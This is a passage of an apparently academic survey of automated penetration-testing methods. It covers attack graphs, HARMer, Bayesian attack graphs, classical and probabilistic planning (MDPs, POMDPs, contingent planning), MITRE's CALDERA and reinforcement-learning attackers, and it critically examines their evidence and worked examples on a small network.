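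Finding a minimum set of steps to block is hard because the benefit of blocking one step depends on which others are blocked. Suppose a network has six attack paths. Step x is on paths 1, 2, 4 and 5, step y is on paths 1, 2 and 3, and step z is on paths 4, 5 and 6. The paths have no other steps in common. Blocking y and z stops all six paths. Blocking x first stops four paths, more than any other step, but paths 3 and 6 then need a block each, making three in all. A program may therefore have to compare combinations of steps.

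Sheyner and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps. They showed that a fast method for solving it would also solve minimum cover, a standard hard problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are attack paths, and each step covers the paths it lies on.

They also give a quick procedure that blocks one step after another until the attacker can't succeed. They present the result as minimal, but the procedure never unblocks anything. If it blocked b and then a in the example, it would stop with both blocked, although blocking a is enough. A second pass could unblock b. Sheyner and Wing's later paper, *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, instead uses standard approximation methods for set cover, which are quick but may block more steps than necessary.

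### HARM and HARMer

Hong and Kim developed the Hierarchical Attack Representation Model (HARM) to make attack graphs more manageable by splitting them into two layers. The upper layer is a graph of which hosts can reach which others. The lower layer has a small attack tree for each host, showing which weaknesses, alone or combined, would let an attacker take it over.

Suppose an attack passes through three hosts, each with five weaknesses, any one of which is enough to compromise it. A graph that distinguishes weaknesses would contain 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 versions of this attack. HARM represents the same attack with one path in the upper layer and three short trees in the lower layer. When an administrator repairs a weakness, only one tree changes.

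The upper layer can still contain too many paths. *Scalable Security Model Generation and Analysis Using k-importance Measures* (2013) reports that HARM still has trouble scaling when evaluating very large networks.

HARMer, the automated red-team tool by Enoch and colleagues, builds a HARM from its scans, and its planning phase then offers three ways to choose an attack. The example network shows how they can differ:

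- **Shortest path.** The tool takes the route through the fewest hosts, which is a-b. If several routes are equally short, it multiplies each host's success probability by the impact of losing that host, adds up the results for each route and picks the highest total.
- **Highest chance of success.** The tool multiplies the probabilities along each route. It would choose a-c-d, with 0.24, over a-b, with 0.18.
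- **Cheapest next host.** Here the attacker doesn't know the whole network and discovers it host by host. From W, step c costs 2 and step b costs 3, so the tool would choose c and then d. The total for a-c-d is 6, although a-b would have cost 5.

HARMer assigns each host one success probability, regardless of how the attacker reaches it. It would therefore use a single probability for D, whereas the example has 0.3 for an attack from W and 0.8 for one from F.

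Enoch and colleagues first demonstrated HARMer on part of a university network with seven hosts. It found six paths to the target and attacked along the shortest, taking over both hosts on it. They then rented 101 virtual machines from Amazon, ran HARMer on one and used the other 100 as targets, first in three separate zones and then in a single zone.

| Phase | Time on the 100 machines |
| --- | --- |
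| Scanning for vulnerabilities | about 2 hours |
| Building the model | about 7 seconds |
| Planning an attack | under 5 seconds |
| Executing the plan | 5 to 21 seconds |

The experiments measured speed but did not test whether the paths HARMer ranked highest worked more often than others, or how many workable paths it missed. The scan of the 100 machines found 2,406 vulnerabilities. HARMer used only the 1,565 with CVE identifiers and discarded the other 841, about a third, because matching them to attacks by name was too difficult. Enoch and colleagues also note that every simulated attacker had the same abilities and that they had not yet built the part of the system that would test defences.

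### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph adds probabilities to the conditions and can update them when new evidence arrives. It is a kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the nodes that directly affect it. Kordy and colleagues treat models based on these networks as one of the two main families in their survey, alongside models derived from threat trees.

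For the example network, assume that the attacker tries each step once as soon as it becomes possible, and carries on even after reading D. The attacker takes over W with probability 0.6 and, if that works, takes over F with probability 0.5. The table for D is:

| Attacker controls | Chance that D falls |
| --- | --- |
| Neither W nor F | 0 |
| W only | 0.3 |
| W and F | 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 |

The last figure is high because the attacker tries both b and d, and D survives only if both fail.

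Before any evidence arrives, the probability that F falls is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Suppose the company then learns that somebody has read D. The new probability for F follows from comparing the two ways this could have happened:

1. F and D both fall with probability 0.30 × 0.86 = 0.258.
2. D falls but F does not with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09.
3. D therefore falls with probability 0.258 + 0.09 = 0.348, the same figure as for the attack tree that counts step a once.
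4. Given that D has fallen, the probability that F fell is 0.258 / 0.348, or about 0.74.

An investigator should therefore check F soon. Further evidence can bring the probability that F fell back down. If the logs show that the attacker reached D directly from W by step b, the probability drops to 0.5, because b explains the loss of D whether or not F fell. If the company instead learns that D is still safe after all the attempts, the probability is 0.30 × 0.14 / 0.652, or about 0.06.

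The result of 0.74 depends on the attacker's behaviour as well as on the network. Suppose the attacker tries b first and stops if it works. The probability that D falls is still 0.348, but D and F now both fall only if b fails and c and d then succeed. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.168, and 0.168 / 0.348 is about 0.48, so the same evidence now makes F more likely safe than not.

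Bayesian networks can't contain loops, but real computer networks often do. If W can reach F and F can reach W, each might help the attacker gain the other. The modeller has to remove the loop without losing a route that matters. Monotonicity helps, because an attacker who keeps W has no reason to take it over again. The calculations can also take exponential time in theory, although Kordy and colleagues consider this acceptable in practice.

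Defenders can use the same calculation before an attack to compare repairs. Enoch and colleagues cite work by Poolsappasit and others, who used Bayesian attack graphs to estimate how likely an attacker is to compromise different parts of a network and to plan defences from the results.

### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers have attached numbers to attack graphs from early on. Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998) described a tool that looks for paths with a high probability of success or paths that require little effort. But published studies have often made up the numbers or taken them from a measure of something else.

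Sheyner and colleagues wanted to know how likely an intruder was to take over the second host in their test network without setting off an alarm, and they acknowledged that they had "arbitrarily assigned" each kind of attack a probability of detection. The intruder's best plan succeeded with probability 0.2. Monitoring the traffic between the two hosts looked much better than monitoring the second host itself, because it reduced this probability to 0.025 rather than 0.16.

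That ranking depends heavily on one of the invented numbers. With the traffic monitored, the intruder's best plan is to attack the second host directly, using one step with a 0.5 chance of going unnoticed and a remote login with a 0.05 chance, for a combined chance of 0.025. If the login's chance were 0.4 instead, the combined chance would be 0.2, and monitoring the second host would be the better choice.

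HARMer calculates the probability that an exploit will succeed by dividing the vulnerability's CVSS base score by 10, so a score of 10 means the exploit always works and a score of 5 means it works half the time. But the base score measures severity, which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage would follow. A devastating flaw can therefore get a high probability even if it is awkward to exploit, while a harmless one gets a low probability however easy it is.

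In the university network, the only weakness listed for two of the seven hosts was that they put timestamps in their network traffic, from which an outsider can estimate how long a machine has been running. Dividing this weakness's score of 2.6 by 10 would give an attacker a 26% chance of taking over the host, although knowing how long a machine has been running doesn't give anyone control of it. Several of the six paths HARMer listed run through one of these two hosts.

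HARMer also derives its attack costs from severity, giving severe flaws a low cost. Its "most likely" and "cheapest" strategies therefore use much the same information, so if both chose the same path, that would not be independent evidence for it.

Another published score would not solve the problem, because "the probability of this flaw" can mean at least three things: the probability that the flaw exists, that somebody will try to exploit it, or that an attempt will succeed. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates whether attackers will use a flaw, whereas step b's 0.3 is the chance that one attempt on D will work. Attackers may ignore a reliable exploit because the software is rare, or constantly try one that nearly always fails.

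The chance that an attempt works also depends on who makes it. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four automated attack tools for a total of 1,700 hours on a cyber range, an isolated network built for such tests. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, MITRE's Caldera compromised 7%, and Infection Monkey compromised none. A success probability therefore depends on both the weakness and the attacker, and anyone who builds a graph with one number per weakness is assuming a particular attacker, intentionally or not.

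### Comparing predictions with attacks

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) reports that the tool detected a security policy violation on a network with hundreds of users, and that the administrators acted on it. But one success doesn't show how often such a tool is right. To measure that, somebody has to record its predictions, have attackers try to break into the same network, and compare the predictions with what the attackers achieve.

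In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested MulVAL on 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. Scripts modelled on the browsing, email and program use of 17 real people played the part of office workers, opening every attachment and clicking every link they were sent. Two teams, one of researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one of specialists from the Swedish armed forces, had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden on some of the machines, using only publicly available tools and exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full control of 40 machines.

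MulVAL produced 495,360 paths from the network's configuration and the output of Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner. Its predictions for full control of each machine compare with the results as follows.

| MulVAL's prediction | Teams gained full control | Teams did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |

The teams took over 8% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as possible to take over and 29% of those it had marked as impossible. MulVAL's predictions were correct for 91 machines, or 46%. Predicting that no machine would be taken over would have been correct for 159, or 80%.

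The 74 machines that the teams did not take over are weak evidence against MulVAL. A machine can be vulnerable even if two teams fail to break into it in two days, and Sommestad and Sandström note that the teams rarely tried the reliable exploits on MulVAL's paths. The 34 machines that the teams took over even though MulVAL had marked them as impossible to compromise are much stronger evidence, because a single successful attack disproves such a prediction.

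They traced these 34 errors to two causes. Nexpose had missed the flaws the teams used on each of the 34 machines. When the researchers added these flaws by hand, MulVAL still got 27 of the machines wrong, because it modelled a remote exploit as giving the attacker only an ordinary user's access, while these flaws give full control. After the researchers corrected this too, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks.

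That correction did not make the tool accurate overall. MulVAL also marks all 40 machines as vulnerable if the analyst counts access at any level as a successful attack, but it then marks the vast majority of the machines that survived as well. This gives a defender little help in deciding what to repair first.

The errors are also less independent than they appear in the table. The teams took over 24 of the 40 machines using one old Windows flaw that Nexpose had missed, so a scanner that detected it might have produced quite different results. The networks were also unusual because some machines had not been updated for a decade, although Sommestad and Sandström argue that such old and well-documented flaws should have helped MulVAL.

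They expect other attack-graph tools to have similar problems because they rely on similar inputs. This is convincing for the missing vulnerabilities, since an earlier test found that scanners detect only about half of those in a network. It is less convincing for the mistake about access levels, because that came from MulVAL's own rules and another tool might not make it.

Other tests sound similar but check something easier. Sommestad and Sandström describe a 2011 study by Zhang and colleagues, who ran MulVAL repeatedly on seven servers and showed that its results changed when the servers did. This tests whether the tool responds sensibly to its inputs, but involves no attacks. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes a "Turing test" of a tool that calculates probabilities for a model of an industrial control system. Such a test checks whether a tool's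 judgements can be told apart from an expert's, so a tool that repeats the experts' mistakes could still pass.

None of these studies checked the probabilities themselves. To find out whether steps assigned a probability of 0.3 succeed about three times in ten, researchers would need many attempts at such steps by attackers of known ability. The Swedish exercise produced 134 attempts, which the teams aimed at whatever looked promising, and MulVAL's predictions were only "possible" or "impossible".

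## Planning an attack under uncertainty

An attack graph shows which steps could follow which, but a tool that carries out an attack has to choose a step, and choose again when one fails. Planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies such choices. A planner takes a description of the starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a course of action. The planning methods tried on penetration tests differ mainly in how much they assume the attacker knows.

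### Planning with a fully known network

Classical planning assumes that the attacker knows everything relevant about the network and that every action works. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013), in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, describe how they connected classical planners to Core Impact, a commercial penetration-testing tool made by their employer, Core Security. They first presented the work in 2010, and the company has used the idea in its products since that year. The system works as follows:

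1. The testing tool collects data on the target's machines, including their operating systems, open ports and services.
2. A conversion program writes these data in the planning language PDDL, along with the preconditions, effects and cost of every exploit the tool has.
3. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at a low total cost.
4. The testing tool carries out that sequence on the real network.

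The preconditions must be detailed, because an exploit that works on one version of an operating system may fail on the next. In the example network, step b would require that the attacker controls W, that W can connect to the right port on D, and that D runs a particular service on a particular version of its operating system, down to the update level. The step would give the attacker control of D and add to the attack's running time. For the time added, Lucangeli Obes and colleagues used each exploit's average running time in Core Security's own tests. They wrote a separate action for each operating system an exploit supports, so almost 300 exploits became about 1,800 actions.

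They tested how the method scales with two planners, Metric-FF and SGPlan, mostly on simulated networks.

| What they increased | Largest reported case | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines in the network | 480 | SGPlan found a plan in 25 seconds |
| Captured machines on the way to the target | 20 | A plan of more than 60 steps, with no increase in memory use |
| Available actions | 1,440, up from 720 | Running time rose by 124% with SGPlan and 163% with Metric-FF |
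| Machines the attacker must capture | 100 out of 200 | Metric-FF found a plan in under 6 seconds |

A planner saves work by looking for one route instead of building the whole graph. But the tests varied the number of machines and the number of stepping stones (captured machines used to reach others) separately. The attack on the network of 480 machines needed only one stepping stone, and the attack with 20 stepping stones was on a network of 120 machines. The results therefore don't show how long a planner would need for an attack with many stepping stones on a large network.

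The problem is also simpler than the planning language suggests. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) points out that each action in this model just moves the attacker from a captured machine to a new one. Like most attack graphs, the model is monotonic, so the attacker never loses a captured machine. With only one target, finding the best plan means finding the shortest route on a map where distance stands for cost. In the example, the best plan is a-b, at a cost of 5.

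Hoffmann wrote Metric-FF and advised Core Security, so he knew the commercial product well. He explains that the company preferred a general planner because it saved development time, could handle several targets and would be easy to extend.

The plan most likely to succeed is a-c-d, with a probability of 0.24, but a-b has the lowest cost. Core Security had statistics on how often each exploit worked, and its product combined them with running time into a single cost. The formula used to combine them can change which plan ranks first. If an analyst divides each step's cost by its chance of success, a-c-d has the lower cost, at about 9.8 against 13.3 for a-b. If the analyst instead adds a penalty proportional to each step's chance of failure, a-b keeps the lower cost however large the penalty is, because the chances of failure add up to 1.1 on both paths.

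The assumption of full knowledge causes more trouble. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues assumed that the tool had already gathered all the network data the planner needed, and named incomplete knowledge as an important open question. According to Hoffmann, the commercial product scans the network extensively before planning, then gives the planner the most plausible configuration of each machine. The scanning takes time and creates a lot of traffic, and some of the guessed configurations will still be wrong.

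Giving the planner full knowledge also makes the simulated attacker unrealistic. In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2018) object that a classical planner may find an efficient attack that a real intruder, who would have to search for it, is unlikely to discover. A defender who wants a list of everything that could go wrong may not mind, but Core Security's staff told Hoffmann that the ideal tool would point out the attacks a real attacker would attempt, because inaccurate warnings waste the security team's time.

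### Steps that can fail

A classical plan is a fixed list of steps, so it doesn't cover what to do if a step fails. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and the costs or rewards. The attacker can't be sure how an action will turn out but always knows the current state. The solution is a policy, which gives the next action for every state the attack might reach, including those that follow a failed step.

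Assume that the attacker in the example tries each step at most once, and continues until D falls or nothing is left to try. The probability of reading D is then 0.348 whatever the order, as in the attack tree that counts step a once. But the order affects the expected cost. After taking over W, the attacker has two sensible options:

- **Start with b.** This costs 3. If b fails, with probability 0.7, the attacker pays 2 for c and, if c works, another 2 for d. The expected cost is 3 + 0.7 × (2 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.1.
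- **Start with c.** This costs 2. If c works, the attacker pays 2 for d, and 3 for b in the one case in five where d fails, or 2.6 on average. If c fails, only b is left, at a cost of 3. The expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.8.

So the better policy starts with c, even though a-b is the single path that takes the least effort. A tool that followed the classical plan and switched to c only after b failed would have the same chance of reading D, but would take slightly more effort on average.

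A low expected cost may not be what a security team wants to know about. Hoffmann thinks it more natural to describe different kinds of attackers by their budgets, and to ask how likely each is to reach the target. For the example network, the answers are:

| Budget | Best policy | Chance of reading D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | a, then b | 0.18 |
| 6 | a, then c, then d | 0.24 |
| 7 or 8 | a, then c; then d if c worked, or b if it failed | 0.33 |
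| 9 | The same, with b as a last resort if d fails | 0.348 |

With a budget of 7, the attacker does much better than on either path alone because the policy chooses the next step based on the result of c.

These figures assume that the attacker tries each step only once. Without this rule, the MDP has a serious flaw, because it treats repeated attempts at an exploit like throws of dice. If every attempt at b has an independent 0.3 chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, and the probability of reading D approaches 1 as the attempts continue. Hoffmann describes this as "waiting for the right outcome".

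In practice, a success rate of 0.3 usually means that the exploit works on about 30% of the machines that look like D from the outside, because only those machines have the weakness. If D is one of the other 70%, it lacks the weakness and every attempt will fail.

Hoffmann's repair is an "apply-once constraint", under which the attacker may try each exploit on each machine only once. The state must then record which exploits are left as well as which machines the attacker controls. The constraint is wrong for exploits that depend on chance conditions, such as which programs are running at the time, but Hoffmann considers these cases infrequent. Core Security could also have built such an MDP easily, using its success statistics directly as probabilities.

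The repair doesn't help with exploits that fail for a shared reason. Suppose two exploits against D both need a certain protection to be off. If the first one fails, the protection is probably on, and the second is likely to fail too. An MDP with fixed probabilities would still give the second exploit its original chance of success. Hoffmann suggests that a modeller could add a rule that excludes related exploits after a failure, but asks whether anyone can do this with a guarantee on the resulting error.

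### Hidden configurations

The alternative is to treat the weakness as the unknown. In his doctoral thesis, *Automated Attack Planning*, Sarraute (2013) explains that he first gave each exploit a probability of success and later found it more natural to place the uncertainty in the state of the network. The target machine's configuration then fully determines an exploit's result, but the attacker doesn't know that configuration.

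This leads to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which researchers write as

⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R, b₀⟩

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and Ω the set of observations an action can return. T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, O the probability of each observation, and R the reward or cost. The initial belief, b₀, assigns a probability to each possible starting state. After each action, the attacker uses the observation to update this belief, and the policy maps the updated belief to the next action.

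Suppose b works only if D has a certain configuration, and the attacker assigns probability 0.3 to D having it. Trying b immediately costs 3 and works with probability 0.3. If it fails, the attacker's probability for that configuration drops to 0 and another attempt is pointless, so the model needs no special rule against retrying.

Now suppose the attacker can first run a perfect scan at a cost of 1, and will try b only if the scan finds the right configuration. The expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9, and the chance of success is the same. The scan saves 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, so it is worth running if it costs less than that.

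A less precise scan is worth less. It might reveal only the family of D's operating system. If D belongs to the vulnerable family with probability 0.6, and half the machines in that family have the right configuration, the expected cost is 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, barely lower than that of trying b without scanning.

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013; first presented in 2012) used a POMDP to mix scans and exploits in this way. The model covers firewalls, exploits that may crash a machine, and exploits that depend on the same protection. The reward for each action combines the value of the machine, if the attacker captures it, with penalties for the time taken and the risk of detection.

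In one example, an attacker targets a single machine that may run either or both of two programs. The attacker has an exploit for each program, but both exploits fail if a memory protection is on. Each program can be absent, present but safe, or present and vulnerable, and the protection can be on or off, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Two further states represent success and giving up.

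Capturing the machine earns a reward of 100, and each action subtracts 10. The last test, 30 days earlier, found the protection off and both programs vulnerable, but updates since then have probably switched the protection on. Once a scan has found the first program, the exploit for the second has about a 20% chance of working. It is worth trying because its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the protection is more likely to be on, and the chance for the second falls to about 5%. Its expected value is then 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so the best policy is to give up on this machine. An MDP with fixed success probabilities would not lower the second exploit's chance after the first one failed.

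The difficulty is the number of joint configurations. Ten machines with 18 possible configurations each have 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, and real machines have many more than 18. The experiments include whole-network solutions for up to six machines with a few exploits, so Hoffmann's later claim that models of more than one host were infeasible is slightly too strong, but it is fair for any network of realistic size.

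Sarraute and colleagues therefore used POMDPs only for attacks on single machines and combined the results by simpler methods:

1. They divide the network at its bottlenecks, the groups of machines that every route to some other part has to pass through. Working back towards the attacker, they add the value of whatever lies behind a bottleneck to the reward for capturing it.
2. Where several routes lead to the same valuable group, they evaluate each route separately and choose the best.
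3. Within a group, they work out which machine the attacker should capture first. Once the attacker controls one machine, the firewall no longer protects the others in the group.
4. For each machine, they solve a small POMDP and store the answer in case the same problem comes up again.

Some of these steps lose information. For example, an attacker might do best by trying one promising exploit on every machine in a group, but the third step commits to a single machine. Sarraute and colleagues showed that such shortcuts can underestimate the attack's value but never overestimate it, as long as the single-machine solutions don't overestimate.

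They compared this method with the full POMDP on networks small enough to run both. The attacks the method found were worth 1.96% less on average and 14.1% less in the worst case, which had six machines and seven exploits. The method finished in under 37 seconds with about 100 machines and 100 exploits.

The low average loss is encouraging, but it comes from networks of only one to six machines, and it rose with network size, reaching 4.37% for six machines. Nobody can measure the loss for 100 machines, because that would require the full solution. The comparison also tests only how well the method solves the model, not whether the model resembles a real attack.

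The initial belief is the least certain part of the model. Sarraute and colleagues estimated it from the results of the previous test and the chance that users had installed updates since, and acknowledged that their account of updates was not realistic. Hoffmann called the question of how to obtain such a belief "still wide open". The belief should describe what an attacker knows, so a company can't derive it from its own records alone.

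Sarraute and colleagues also left open whether their method was more cost-effective than scanning everything first and then using a classical planner. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reviewed the work seven years later and found the answer still uncertain.

### Planning without probabilities

Contingent planning is a compromise that still models the attacker's ignorance, but without probabilities. The modeller lists the configurations each machine might have. For D, the list would contain two configurations, one with the weakness behind b and one without it.

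The solution is a plan that branches after each scan or exploit, depending on what the attacker observes. On the example network, the plan could be to try b, then stop if it works or continue with c if it doesn't.

Ordinary contingent planning requires every branch to end at the goal, which is impossible here because some networks have no route to the target. Shmaryahu and colleagues therefore let the planner end a branch short of the goal, but only after it has proved that no route to the target is left. A give-up action would also solve the problem, but the modeller would have to assign it a cost.

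The test cases came from scans of two organisations' networks. They also included operating systems and programs that each machine might have been running but wasn't, to represent the attacker's ignorance. The planner took 116 seconds for a network with 35 vulnerable machines and 3,270 seconds, almost an hour, for one with 95. A POMDP of the smaller network would have had about 2⁸⁷⁵⁰ states.

The test of the smaller network was easier than these figures suggest. Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017) explain in *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, an earlier account of the work, that the planner could include a scan for the wrong operating system but then followed only the branch that matched the machine's real set-up. The plan therefore branched only on whether exploits worked, whereas a complete plan for an attacker who didn't know the operating systems would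 have had more branches.

To measure what they lost by dropping the probabilities, they compared the two methods on tiny networks sampled from the same scans. These are four of the six results:

| Machines | Programs | Vulnerabilities | POMDP: reward and time | Contingent plan: reward and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 291 in 0.75 seconds | 256 in 0.009 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 270 in 587 seconds | 245 in 0.18 seconds |
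| 3 | 4 | 6 | 139 in 3,349 seconds | 115 in 0.19 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | no solution | 104 in 0.3 seconds |

In every case where the POMDP had a solution, the contingent plan earned between 80% and 93% of that solution's reward and was often found thousands of times faster. Some of the reward is lost because the planner chooses the next machine by the shortest route to the target, ignoring costs and probabilities. In the example network, it would choose b before c, which is the higher-cost order.

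The rewards in this comparison are partly arbitrary. The attacker earned 1,000 for capturing a target and lost 1,000 for giving up too early. Shmaryahu and colleagues call these numbers the weakest part of their model, because they chose them to encourage sensible behaviour and had no data to support them. No one carried out the plans, and the scanner reported vulnerabilities that might not exist, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the attacks would have worked.

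### Discoveries that nobody can list in advance

All of these models need a list of what the attacker might find. *Automated Adversary Emulation*, written at MITRE in 2018 by Miller, Alford and colleagues, argues that a real attacker can't write such a list. It draws on their work on CALDERA, MITRE's free tool for imitating attackers.

Before trying an exploit, the attacker may not know whether the target has the weakness or whether the attempt will work, but each question has only two possible answers. If the attacker takes over F and collects the login details stored there, the possible results can't all be listed in advance. The attacker might find nothing, unfamiliar accounts, or a mixture of logins that work now and logins that may be useful later, and can't name the accounts or the machines they open before looking. Miller and colleagues call this unbounded uncertainty.

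An attacker may be unsure whether a fact is true, or may be unaware of the fact. Two sets express this difference. P contains every fact that could be true or false of the network, and Fᵢ contains only the facts the attacker is aware of at step i. In the example, "the backup account can log in to D" is in P from the start. It enters Fᵢ only when the attacker discovers the account, and even then the attacker may not know whether it is true. A POMDP can assign a probability, even a low one, only to facts already on its list.

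A modeller could avoid this problem by adding a general possibility, such as "the attacker finds some useful account". Miller and colleagues accept that this works in the abstract. But the plan would no longer specify which account gives access to which machine, so a tool couldn't carry it out.

A company that tests its own network could also supply the missing list from its records of accounts and machines. Miller and colleagues wanted a tool that works without such records, because they take time to collect and are almost impossible to keep complete. Giving the planner these records does no harm if the company wants to know which paths exist, but it would spoil a test of how an uninformed intruder would behave.

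Their conclusion is that planning and acting have to alternate. CALDERA repeated six steps:

1. Update the record of what the attacker knows and controls.
2. Find every action whose preconditions now hold.
3. Build a set of plausible plans that begin with those actions.
4. Give each plan a score.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best plan.
6. Observe the result, and return to the first step unless the attacker has reached the goal.

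The update in the first step is necessary because an action can change the network in ways the attacker didn't intend. A failed attack may lock an account or crash a server, for example. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) notes that traditional tools need explicit instructions to discard facts that are no longer true.

The score of a plan p with actions a₁ to aₙ is

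S(p) = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n

where R(aᵢ) is the reward for the action at position i. Later rewards therefore count for less. A plan with rewards of 1, 1 and 9 scores 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5, and beats a plan with a single reward of 4. The attacker accepts two minor steps for the sake of a valuable third one. If the first step goes well and nothing else changes, the rest of the plan scores 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 in the next round, so the planner has even more reason to continue.

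The formula leaves out the probability that an action works. It also gives the same reward for an action wherever the attacker performs it, so collecting logins on an unimportant laptop counts as much as collecting them on F.

Miller and colleagues tried three ways of building the plans. In the first, the planner generated many complete networks that fitted the known facts, planned an attack on each, and carried out the first action that was most often best. In a simulator, this method beat both a fixed sequence of actions and a strategy that always chose the action with the highest immediate reward. But generating whole networks was slow, and the planner became less accurate the more it had to guess. In the second method, the planner guessed only a few missing facts, such as which accounts had administrator rights on a known machine, and performed considerably better.

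Neither method suited CALDERA, which kept far more detailed records than the simulator. The deployed planner instead searched all sequences of actions up to a fixed length, assuming that each action would have its stated effects. If an action was meant to discover machines, the planner added one unnamed machine to its records and continued, although the real action might find none or many. To save time, it never explored the same action twice, and it explored only one of several actions with the same effects.

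The evidence for this third planner is much weaker than for the other two. Miller and colleagues report that it took full control of laboratory networks and was easier to extend than the fixed procedure it replaced, but they had "not conducted any rigorous trials". They also acknowledge that the search becomes unmanageable as plans get longer and the network grows. The planner also couldn't reliably target a chosen machine. Testing whether an intruder could read D would have required adjusting the rewards by hand, with no guarantee of finding a good route. CALDERA's poor result in Holm and Helgeson's tests reflects its whole library of techniques, so it doesn't isolate the planner's performance.

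By 2022, MITRE had stopped including goal-oriented planning in CALDERA. Writing the model had been a bigger obstacle than searching for a plan. Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022) explain in *CALDERA* that its developers were adding techniques faster than anyone could write the full preconditions and effects that such a planner needs. The tool then had nearly a thousand techniques, many imported automatically from another project. Its supplied planners either worked through the chosen techniques in a fixed order of priority or grouped them into stages of an attack.

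The simpler planners are vulnerable to deception by the blue team. If defenders leave fake passwords on a machine, a tool with fixed priorities may try every one, which a human intruder probably wouldn't do. Alford and colleagues expected proper planners to choose more carefully, and hoped that software could learn the missing preconditions and effects from records of past actions.

CALDERA is still in use, and its developers now write the name as Caldera. It joined the Apache Software Foundation's programme for new projects on 19 December 2025, according to the foundation's board minutes. The project's page, MITRE's *Caldera*, still describes it as an active MITRE research project.

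## Attackers that learn: simulators and language-model agents

A planner can use only the actions that someone has described to it, and writing those descriptions proved too much work for CALDERA's developers. Learning avoids some of that work. A program can use trial and error, usually on a simulated network, to discover which actions are effective. Or it can use a large language model, which has learned a lot about attacks from its training text.

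### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent attempts a task many times and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. The task is modelled as an MDP. The state is what the attacker controls and which steps have already failed. An action is an attempt at a step, the reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions. Unlike a planner, the agent doesn't know each step's chance of success in advance.

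Suppose that in the example network the agent earns 20 for reading D, pays the cost of every step and may try each step once. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, x) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action x in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. All entries start at 0, and after each action the program updates one of them:

new Q(s, x) = Q(s, x) + α[r + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, x)]

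Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in that state, and α is the learning rate, say 0.1.

If the agent controls W and F, tries d and succeeds, it receives 20 − 2 = 18, so its estimate for d rises from 0 to 1.8. The next time it takes over F by step c, it loses 2 and reaches a state whose best estimate is 1.8, so its estimate for c moves to 0.1 × (−2 + 1.8) = −0.02. The effect of the reward spreads back from the goal to earlier actions, one step at a time. With enough attempts, the estimates for an attacker who has just taken over W approach 6.8 for c and 6.5 for b. The agent learns to start with c, as in the best MDP policy. It must sometimes try actions with lower estimates, or one unlucky attempt at c could stop it from ever trying c again.

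The agent needs many attempts because the difference between 6.8 and 6.5 is tiny compared with the effect of luck on a single attempt, which can end anywhere from −7 to 17. It would take roughly 9,000 attempts with each opening step before the two averages differed by two standard errors. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exploit takes 10 to 20 minutes on real machines. At that speed, the 18,000 attempts would take more than four months, even if each consisted of a single action. A simulator that takes a millisecond per action could run them in about a minute.

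A table also becomes impractical when a network has too many states to list. Many researchers replace it with a neural network that estimates Q for states that did not appear in training. Learning can also start from an existing attack model. Hu and colleagues, for example, built an attack tree with MulVAL and trained a neural network of this kind to find the most exploitable path through it.

### Two simulators

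Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing*, compare the simulators that researchers have used for this training.

Network Attack Simulator, from 2019, is among the simplest simulators. It divides a network into subnets separated by firewalls. Each machine has a value to the attacker and a list of services, and each exploit has a cost and a success rate. The agent can scan machines or try to exploit their services. Scanning helps it choose an exploit but isn't required, so it can also capture a machine by trying every exploit in turn. The network never changes and no defender takes part, although the firewalls and success rates represent some defence indirectly. Step d of the example would be awkward to include because it uses D's trust in an account, not a flaw in a service.

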